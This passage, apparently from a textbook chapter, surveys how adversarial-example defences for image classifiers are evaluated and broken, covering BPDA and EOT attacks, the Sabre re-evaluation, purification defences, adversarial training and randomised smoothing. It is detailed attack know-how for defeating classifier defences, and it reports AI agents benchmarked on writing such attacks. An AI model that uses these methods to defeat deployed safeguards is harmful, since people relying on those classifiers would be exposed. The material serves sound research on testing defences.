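An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. A mechanism that obstructs the attack on the real defence will probably obstruct it in this test too, because most of the network is unchanged.

The test is too easy unless random search does clearly worse than the attack. An evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner variants or by moving the boundary closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack passes. This gives the evaluator some freedom to choose a version that a weak attack can pass, so the margin over random search is as important as the score.

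When a defence includes a detector, the attack needs two tests. In the regular test, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test by luck, because the detector was built for a different classification problem and may rarely reject anything. In the inverted test, the attack must therefore find planted examples that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

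Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to thirteen published defences with flawed evaluations, and it flagged eleven, including thermometer encoding. Six of the thirteen also belong to the 2020 batch, and the method flagged five of those, including k-winners-take-all and *The Odds are Odd*.

Nobody had yet broken two of the eleven defences. Against the first, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The researchers traced this to layers that rescale their inputs using running averages. The designers' code had left these averages free to change during the attack, so the network kept changing. With the averages fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence was a detector, and its designers had ignored the detection step in their attack. An attack that imitated the inner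 features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 on the test and cut the detector's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that the method missed show its limits. EMPIR's designers had misused a sound attack by moving each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. If the network was already wrong, the attack could correct its mistake. The test cannot expose this fault because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. For the other defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

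An attack that passes the test may still be too weak, since real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. If an attack fails, that is a reason to distrust the evaluation, but it does not show that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a mathematical proof, which is a reason to distrust the proof whether or not the theorem is true. In four cases, the attack that had broken a defence still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

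### Signs that an attack has gone wrong

The planting method shows that an attack is too weak but not why. Pintor and colleagues look for the reason by recording what happens during the attack. They describe six failures, each with a sign that software can detect.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
| Unstable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at points within 0.001 of the image | EOT |
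| The attack discards a success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the network | Return the best image found |
| The attack stops too soon | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Larger steps or more of them |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Include the missing part |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

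The third failure was surprisingly common. The PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks returned the last image they reached, even if that image was harmless and an earlier one was adversarial. For 23% of the images, the original attack on k-winners-take-all found an adversarial example but returned a harmless image instead.

Pintor and colleagues found the sixth sign in all six further models on which they ran Auto-PGD, taken from RobustBench or the designers' own code. For every model, attacks without a budget failed on at least two of ten images. They conclude that all six evaluations were unreliable. The failures mean that the attacks could be improved, but they don't show how much lower the measured accuracy would then be.

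In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD against small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies showed much the same rise in loss, and their successive gradients were about as similar to each other. A smooth attack run is therefore weak evidence of how robust a network is.

### How one weight can mislead

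An attack on a detector often has two aims, to fool the classifier and to avoid detection. Many evaluators combine the two in a weighted sum. The result can depend heavily on the weight, as it does for a recent defence of CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written descriptions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base *Backdoor as Probe* on the premise that adversarial perturbations shift a network's inner activations in a characteristic direction. They edit one layer so that a shift in this direction produces a strong response, p(x), while ordinary images produce almost none. If the response reaches a threshold τ, the defence adds its own small perturbation to move the image's representation back towards those of ordinary images. This raised average robust accuracy across 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% against ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255.

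The researchers also built an adaptive attack, which maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y) - \beta\,\max(p(x')-\tau,\,0).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the edited classifier, and the second, weighted by β, penalises detection. They tried four values of β on ImageNet.

| β | Robust accuracy without the defence | Robust accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
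| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

A small penalty helps the attacker, but at β = 1 robust accuracy rises again because the attack has weakened, not because the network has become more robust. This shows on the undefended model, where the attack fails on 2.6% of images at β = 1 but succeeds on all of them without the penalty. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a large β weakens the attack.

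A single pixel illustrates the cause. Suppose brightening the pixel raises the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.2 and the detector's response at a rate of 0.5. The combined slope is 0.2 − 0.5β. This is 0.15 when β = 0.1, so PGD brightens the pixel, but it is −0.3 when β = 1, so PGD darkens the pixel and lowers the classifier's loss.

The attacker may choose β, so the defence's robust accuracy on ImageNet is at most 27.2%. The attacker may also choose a different β for each image, so an evaluator should count an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. This can only lower the figure, and trying values of β between 0.1 and 1 might lower it further.

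More seriously, the attack leaves out the correction step. It maximises the loss on x′, but the defence corrects every image it flags before classifying it. An attack on the full defence would measure the loss after correction and use BPDA where the gradient is missing. Ten steps are also few for an attack with two competing aims. For these reasons, 27.2% is a loose upper bound. An attacker could also avoid choosing a weight by imitating the inner features of a real image from another class, as the re-evaluators did against *The Odds are Odd*.

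### One wrong line of code

Even a well-designed attack can fail because of a programming error. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defence that processes an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. According to the Sabre paper, which a leading security conference had accepted, attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

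The published results already showed signs of a faulty evaluation. The paper reported about 93% accuracy for Sabre at ε = 0.5, which is impossible under a working attack. On speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. The paper also gave the accuracy of an earlier defence, adversarial training, as about 30% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, when the correct figure is around 90%.

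Carlini found the cause in the code. The designers had applied BPDA to the processing step, although it already had a usable gradient, and this only weakened the attack. They responded with new versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change.

| Version | Fault in the evaluation | Change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA | Remove it | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
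| Second | A rounding step with a backward slope | Add BPDA | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
| Third | A rounding step with zero gradient | Ignore the rounding while searching | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raises accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The second version is a clear case of gradient masking. The designers wanted a rounding function with a gradient, but their formula equals the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input. The output therefore falls slightly between jumps, while the jumps go up. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny downward slope makes it change the pixel in the wrong direction.

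The 79% on MNIST comes from rounding. Most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white, and this version rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, but it still rounds to 0. Rounding therefore does protect such images, but earlier work had achieved 87% with rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre made the result worse. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time.

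The designers told Carlini that rounding had always been part of the defence, and later that a version without rounding matched their original experiments. These statements cannot both be true. Carlini also found that the fourth version did not reproduce the published results. Anyone checking a defence therefore needs the exact code and trained network that produced the reported results, because otherwise the designers can answer every successful attack with a new version.

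Sabre's designers had also claimed robustness against adaptive attacks because AutoAttack did no better than PGD. AutoAttack is not adaptive, since Croce and Hein chose its attacks before Sabre existed. They describe it as complementary to adaptive attacks.

### Who tests the defences

Independent researchers build and test most of these attacks, but they have little incentive to test any particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field does not usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution. Researchers instead publish attacks on eight, ten or thirteen defences at once, ideally with a new lesson. These re-evaluations have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, a small part of the literature. A search of about 612,000 papers from a ten-year period found 1,652 that possibly proposed a defence, though some were false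 matches.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents could do the testing. An agent receives a defence's code and a description of the defence, such as the paper, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The score is the defence's accuracy on those images, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

To collect the defences, the researchers narrowed the 1,652 papers to 211 that had public code and differed from one another. Most of that code still would not run after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 from a Google self-study course that had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

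In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the textbook versions but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the textbook versions. The textbook versions also implement published defences, so much of the gap between the two sets probably comes from the difficulty of working with messy research code. The two agents rank in opposite order on the two sets, so success on textbook exercises is a poor predictor of success on real code.

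Some of the defences already had published attacks, which may have been in the models' training data. But giving an agent the paper that describes the attack did not improve its success rate much. The scores apply only to agents from early 2025.

A language model can also help with the simpler task of reading a paper critically. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist for evaluations and pictures of pages from the Sabre paper, and asked it to name one concerning thing about a particular figure or paragraph. It pointed out the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack. Carlini told it where to look, so this doesn't show that it would have found the errors on its own.

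## A full case: defences that move inputs back towards the data

Purification defences assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, so moving an input back onto it should undo the attack. This premise is false on the concentric spheres, but it might hold for images. Researchers have tested it on images with three kinds of generative model.

### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples mainly lie where the training distribution has low probability. A classifier is trained on few examples from such regions, so its predictions there are unreliable. They compared this to training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

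To estimate how probable an image is, they used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image one value at a time, row by row. For each value it assigns a probability to all 256 brightness levels, given the values before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The PixelCNN was trained only on unaltered images, without any information about the attacks or the classifier. It still gave systematically lower probabilities to CIFAR-10 images after an attack had changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

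That supports the premise, but random changes of the same size also made the images less probable. An ordinary network still classified 87% of the randomly changed images correctly, compared with 0% under the strongest gradient attacks. Low probability alone therefore does not make a classifier fail. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many neural networks share.

PixelDefend tries to find a more probable image close to the input:

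1. Start with the first value in the image.
2. Consider every brightness level within a fixed distance of it (16 levels on CIFAR-10).
3. Choose the level that the PixelCNN rates most probable, given the values already purified.
4. Repeat for the next value until the image is complete.

A value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The permitted distance should exceed the attacker's budget so that the method can undo the attack. If the distance is far too large, every image turns into the same highly probable picture.

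Choosing the best level at each step does not always give the most probable image. Suppose the first level could be a, with probability 0.6, or b, with probability 0.4. If the best continuation has probability 0.3 after a and 0.9 after b, the method chooses a and ends with an image of probability 0.18, although b would have given 0.36. The purified images were still less probable than ordinary ones. A standard gradient-based optimiser did worse, usually making the images less probable than before.

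At a budget of 8/255, PixelDefend raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. Accuracy was 70% when FGSM adversarial training was combined with a variant of PixelDefend that leaves probable images unchanged. But these attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier.

Song and colleagues also tried to attack the complete system. They unrolled the purification into one very deep differentiable network, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the images unchanged. Producing 100 of these images took about ten hours. They concluded that adversarial examples for the complete system are hard to find. They also argued that a perturbation that raises an image's probability is unlikely to also fool the classifier, because they had trained the generative model and the classifier separately.

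An attack that returns its input unchanged provides no evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradients with BPDA, pretending that the purifier returns its input, which is nearly true because no value moves by more than 16 levels. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a network with PGD adversarial training gave no more robustness than the training alone. (They used a newer version of the PixelCNN, so they did not attack exactly the same system.)

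This attack doesn't settle whether the premise is false. The classifier failed on purified images, but PixelDefend may not have moved those images all the way back to the manifold.

### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The defence uses the range of G, the set of all images G can produce, as a stand-in for the data manifold.

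To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input. In the main experiments it ran 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points and kept the best result. The classifier then received G(z) instead of x.

On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% for four classifiers under three white-box attacks. They attributed this robustness partly to the descent loop, because a white-box attacker has to compute gradients through all its steps. One classifier's accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200.

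A defence can make gradients hard to compute without making the model robust, and the published results already contained a warning sign. The table compares FGSM attacks at ε = 0.3 by an attacker with full access and by one who could only train a substitute network. The ranges cover two substitutes.

| Classifier | Accuracy, attack made on a substitute | Accuracy, attack with full access |
|---|---|---|
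| A | 91.4–93.1% | 98.8% |
| B | 88.4–90.6% | 95.6% |
| C | 92.2–93.6% | 98.9% |
| D | 91.6–92.7% | 98.0% |

For all four classifiers, the white-box attacker did worse. When the attack came from a substitute network and did not depend on the loop's gradients, accuracy fell once the number of steps passed a certain point, because a closer match to the input also reproduces more of the perturbation. A longer loop therefore probably helped against a white-box attacker at least partly because it made the gradients worse.

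### A perfect projector and the real one

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN in two ways. They first supposed that it worked perfectly and always returned the nearest image in the generator's range. A perfect projector leaves any image in that range unchanged, so they could use a change of variables and search for a suitable z directly. They minimised

$$\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

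where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier's answer gets worse and c sets its weight. The search took less than a minute per image and always succeeded. It needed an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier, an increase by a factor of 1.46.

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its descent loop does not reliably return to the image the attacker chose, even though that image is in the generator's range. Athalye and colleagues attacked the real system with BPDA, as they had PixelDefend. This attack reduced accuracy to 55%, with changes of up to about 4.0 in ℓ2 distance.

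The attack on the perfect projector refutes the defence's premise, because it shows that adversarial examples remain even when inputs are moved exactly onto this generator's range. The 45% figure applies only to one implementation under one attack, so 55% is an upper bound on that implementation's robust accuracy. The remaining accuracy comes from errors in the projection, so it is not evidence for the premise. A more accurate projection would bring the system closer to the version that Athalye and colleagues could always fool.

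But the generator's range differs from the true data manifold. A GAN can produce malformed digits, and some of the adversarial examples may be among them. So the result doesn't establish whether such a defence would work with an exact description of the manifold.

A short calculation shows what a perfect projector could achieve in that case. Suppose x lies on the manifold, and an attacker moves it to x′, at most ε away. The projector returns the manifold point P(x′) nearest to x′. Since x is itself a manifold point within ε of x′, P(x′) cannot be farther than ε from x′. By the triangle inequality,

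$$\lVert P(x')-x\rVert \le \lVert P(x')-x'\rVert + \lVert x'-x\rVert \le 2\varepsilon.$$

If the classifier makes no errors on the manifold within 2ε of x, the purified system withstands every perturbation up to ε. If the classifier makes an error on the manifold within ε of x, the attacker can submit that image directly, and purification leaves it unchanged. So the smallest successful perturbation is between half and all of the distance from x to the nearest error on the manifold.

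With errors about 2.1 away, the attacker would need to move an input by roughly 1.05 to 2.1. Attacking the undefended classifier required a distance of 1.45, so even a perfect projector might not help. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are averages and real digits are not exactly in the generator's range. Purification can work well only if the classifier makes few errors on the manifold itself.

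### Evidence from letters and digits

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined whether the premise holds for images. They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape. They knew how each picture was made, so they could measure how far an adversarial example was from the manifold.

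Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold at almost a right angle. When the researchers looked for the nearest picture on the manifold, they almost always recovered the original image. These results are good evidence for the premise, and in these cases an accurate purifier would undo the attack. The researchers found the same pattern on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

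However, a random perturbation would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. The pictures have 784 pixels, but for a given letter and font only six numbers control the transformation. If the manifold is locally six-dimensional, on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along it. Almost any small change therefore leaves the manifold, so leaving it cannot explain why adversarial changes are so much more harmful than random ones. PixelDefend's experiment with random noise suggests the same problem with the premise.

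Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They changed the numbers from which a generative model produces an image, rather than the pixels directly, and used a separate model for each class to keep the true label fixed. Some changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones and usually required larger changes to the image.

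More training data made attacks on the manifold less successful, but it had little effect on ordinary attacks unless the network was also adversarially trained. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors, like mistakes on new test images. This agrees with the result on the spheres, where the quadratic network learned a perfect solution from unlimited data. It also suggests that a purifier would become more useful as the classifier's ordinary accuracy improved.

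On real images the evidence is weaker because it depends on a learned manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples are not strictly on the true manifold. On photographs of faces, most of their examples did not look very realistic.

### Squiggles

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides the strongest evidence for the premise. It introduces Squiggles, a family of datasets in which a network has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A list of numbers determines each curve, so a program can generate as many images as needed and compute their correct labels. Unlike the spheres, the images make sense to a person.

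Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million images of 60 × 60 pixels. They attacked it on the manifold by changing the numbers that define a curve, and off the manifold by changing pixels. After each attack on the manifold, they recomputed the correct label, because the change might have made the curve cross itself.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
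| Ordinary | On the numbers behind the curve | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | On pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random pixel noise | On pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

Few attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded, and those that did mostly involved curves that people also find difficult. Almost all the obvious mistakes required leaving the manifold. A perfect projector would therefore probably be a good defence on this dataset, at least against small changes.

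The 94.8% is still only an upper bound. Kindermans and Staats tried nine attack sizes, and accuracy was lowest at a medium size and rose at larger ones. They explain that large changes often turn a difficult curve into an easy one. But accuracy under a good attack would not rise as the allowed size increased. Some of the attack's attempts were also wasted because they changed the true label. A search that kept the label fixed and chose the best size for each image might find more errors.

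Kindermans and Staats think training with noise helps because it extends the manifold to include the attacked images, and they take this as further support for the premise. Noise might also work by discouraging the network from using fragile features, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The benefit shrank on larger images. At 120 × 120 pixels and twice the ℓ2 budget, which keeps the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%.

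For photographs, the premise is hard even to state precisely. Lenses distort pictures differently and file compression adds artefacts, so it is unclear which small changes take a photograph off the manifold. Some photographs also have no single correct label, such as a well-known ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

Kindermans and Staats conclude that the concept behind PixelDefend and Defense-GAN is sound, and that they failed in practice because learning an accurate manifold is extremely difficult. But the classifier must also make almost no errors on the manifold, which took 66 million correctly labelled images even for the narrow task of recognising crossed curves. With about 33,000 images, the same network reached only 89.35% accuracy before any attack.

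### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which now generate many realistic images, gave the premise another chance. Such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to an image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses this ability in two steps:

1. Add a limited amount of noise to the input.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise, then classify the result.

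The method treats the perturbation as if it were noise. In theory, the noisy versions of an image and its adversarial counterpart become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise destroys the content of the image, while too little leaves the perturbation in place.

For an image that remains recognisable, this argument is weaker than it sounds. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of d = 1.72. If the defence adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value, someone who knows both images can tell which one a noisy copy came from with probability

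$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right).$$

For σ = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, this is 99.97%. Reducing it to 55%, close to guessing, would take a σ of almost 7, which would destroy the picture. So at any useful noise level, most of the information about the perturbation survives. The defence depends on the denoiser ignoring that information, and an attacker can look for perturbations that it does not ignore.

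"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of celebrity faces, and reported much better results than earlier defences. Its evaluation was more careful than those of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. It gave a way to compute gradients through the whole purification process, and used AutoAttack as well as BPDA combined with EOT. The paper also acknowledged that purification is slow and that the model is sensitive to colour changes.

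The obstacles that had protected earlier purifiers also protected diffusion purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of existing attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute gradients, and randomness. It introduces an attack that deals with all three and reports that it succeeds. The early claims therefore overstated how well these defences resist that attack, even though their designers had tested them with adaptive attacks.

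Slow purification makes such overestimates likely, because every attack step requires running the purifier. With 200 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, an attack needs 400,000 runs of the denoiser per image. Evaluators therefore have good reason to run a weaker attack, but a white-box attacker does not have to. The attack on k-winners-take-all used about two million evaluations per image, so 400,000 is feasible.

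New versions have appeared faster than thorough tests of them. *Purify++* (2023) claimed state-of-the-art results with a better diffusion model and tighter control of the randomness. Other researchers guide the denoising with the input image. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) says this is meant to ease the trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the picture. However, the guiding image contains the perturbation, so guidance also gives the attacker a second way to influence the result. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that the 2023 re-evaluation concentrated on unguided purification, and that the guided methods still lacked a basic evaluation. The MEFA framework of 2026 removes one obstacle to such tests, the memory needed to compute exact gradients.

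### What the spheres would have predicted

Gilmer and colleagues name PixelDefend and Defense-GAN as defences that assume adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, an assumption their spheres dataset contradicts. The spheres result predicts that even a defence that projected inputs perfectly onto the manifold would leave errors there, so an attacker would only have to make a somewhat larger change. The required change grew by a factor of about two on the spheres and 1.46 for Defense-GAN.

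No one could have predicted from the spheres that PixelDefend would fall to 9% or that the real Defense-GAN would keep 55% under BPDA, because both figures depend on how the actual purifier differs from a perfect one. The spheres also don't explain the high robustness claimed for diffusion purification, which depended on how well the designers could attack a slow and random system. A designer who took the counterexample seriously would still have had good reason to search the generator's range for errors before building anything. Athalye and colleagues did this in less than a minute per image.

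Purification remains useful against attackers who do not know about it. When attackers used substitute networks, Defense-GAN raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on ordinary MNIST images from 21–81% to 89–93%. On pictures of clothing, accuracy reached only 42–61%, although even people find images altered that much difficult to classify. PixelDefend also works with an existing classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 85%.

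Against a white-box attacker, a purifier has to do better than adversarial training under the same strong attack, and PixelDefend did not. Denoisers are better justified in randomised smoothing, where the guarantee is proved without assuming that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

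## Defences that have withstood adaptive attacks

Two kinds of defence have kept most of their claimed robustness under adaptive attack: adversarial training, and certified defences such as randomised smoothing, which come with a proof of robustness.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

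$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Each training step approximates the inner maximum:

1. Run PGD on a batch of training images against the current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

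The attack has to start again at every training step because the weights have changed. With the usual ten PGD steps, training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the score is x₁ + kx₂. At (1, 0) the score is 1 for every k, so the training data do not determine k. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score to 1 − ε(1 + |k|). With ε = 0.1, this is −0.1 for k = 10 and 0.9 for k = 0. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore pushes k towards 0, which removes the tilt without anyone having to identify it as the problem.

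Adversarial training requires no theory of why adversarial examples exist, but it needs a strong attack inside the training loop. If that attack is weak, the network may learn to resist only that attack, as happened with FGSM and thermometer encoding.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 for Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training. RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, now lists 44.04% at 8/255, almost the same ε. Later attacks have therefore lowered the figure by only about three points, far less than thermometer encoding lost in a single re-evaluation.

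### What raised robust accuracy

The table shows selected adversarially trained networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
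| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They produced the synthetic images with generative models, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

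Size alone does not explain the gain. With the same amount of computation as the 2023 network, which has 267 million weights, Bartoldson and colleagues trained one with 79 million weights on more images. It reached 71.59%, almost a point higher. They had predicted this by training many networks and fitting a formula to the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but leave E unchanged. The constants B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

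Bartoldson and colleagues use this formula to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same kind of network and training, so a better method could change it.

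Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked images rather than the network. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy was about 64%, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. The attack had, for instance, made a horse look like another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer fitted their labels. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

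This casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true class. The number of invalid images is uncertain because it is based on three participants, all from the research team. Even after the correction, about one image in five remains open to attack.

### Additions to adversarial training

Several defences add a mechanism to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. Another defence adds a block based on differential equations (a neural ODE). RobustBench lists the results under AutoAttack and under stronger attacks suited to each addition. The last row comes from RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

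| Addition and base network | Base network alone | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack left accuracy below the base network's. The attacks on MeanSparse used BPDA, and the attack on the neural ODE reused adversarial images made against its base network. These defences still have high robust accuracy because of adversarial training. A reader should therefore compare such a defence with its own base network, not with an undefended one.

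The ranking is also selective. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that public leaderboards excluded methods that were hard to evaluate, such as those with randomness or non-differentiable parts. Adversarial training was easier to include because it leaves the network's gradients usable. A randomised defence that worked might be missing from the ranking, although the re-evaluations so far give little reason to expect one.

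### The cost in accuracy and the limits of the trained norm

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50% accuracy. On average, the robust models were 12.01 percentage points less accurate, and the ten most robust were 5.85 points less accurate.

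The best ordinary classifier often has a different design, so robustness does not explain all of this gap. The average gap was 7.59 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap is larger on harder datasets. The ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary one by 13.06 points on ImageNet and 21.21 points on CIFAR-100.

Bunzel argues that designers should report this gap, because someone deciding whether to use a robust model needs to know what it costs. Suppose that every mistake matters equally and that the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong. The best robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of the inputs are attacks. (At that share, its 5.82-point disadvantage on ordinary images cancels its 73.71-point advantage on attacked ones.)

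The robustness also depends on the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other norms. For example, a change of 0.5 to one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of only 0.5, but it is about sixteen times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so training at that budget never includes it.

Nobody had broken the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested it against other kinds of change in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They let the attacker change the background freely, but not the digit or the pixels next to it. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image in a random direction and needed a median of six tries to fool the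 network. Neither result breaks the defence, because its designers claimed nothing about such changes.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a robustness guarantee by taking its most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. The method adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value in the image. The underlying classifier usually has to be trained on noisy images, since it would otherwise misclassify many of the copies.

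Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The proof considers the worst possible classifier with these probabilities. When an attacker moves the image by a distance t, the probability of A falls furthest if a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the copies labelled A from the rest. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ). A remains the most probable label as long as the first value is larger than the second, and solving for t gives the formula.

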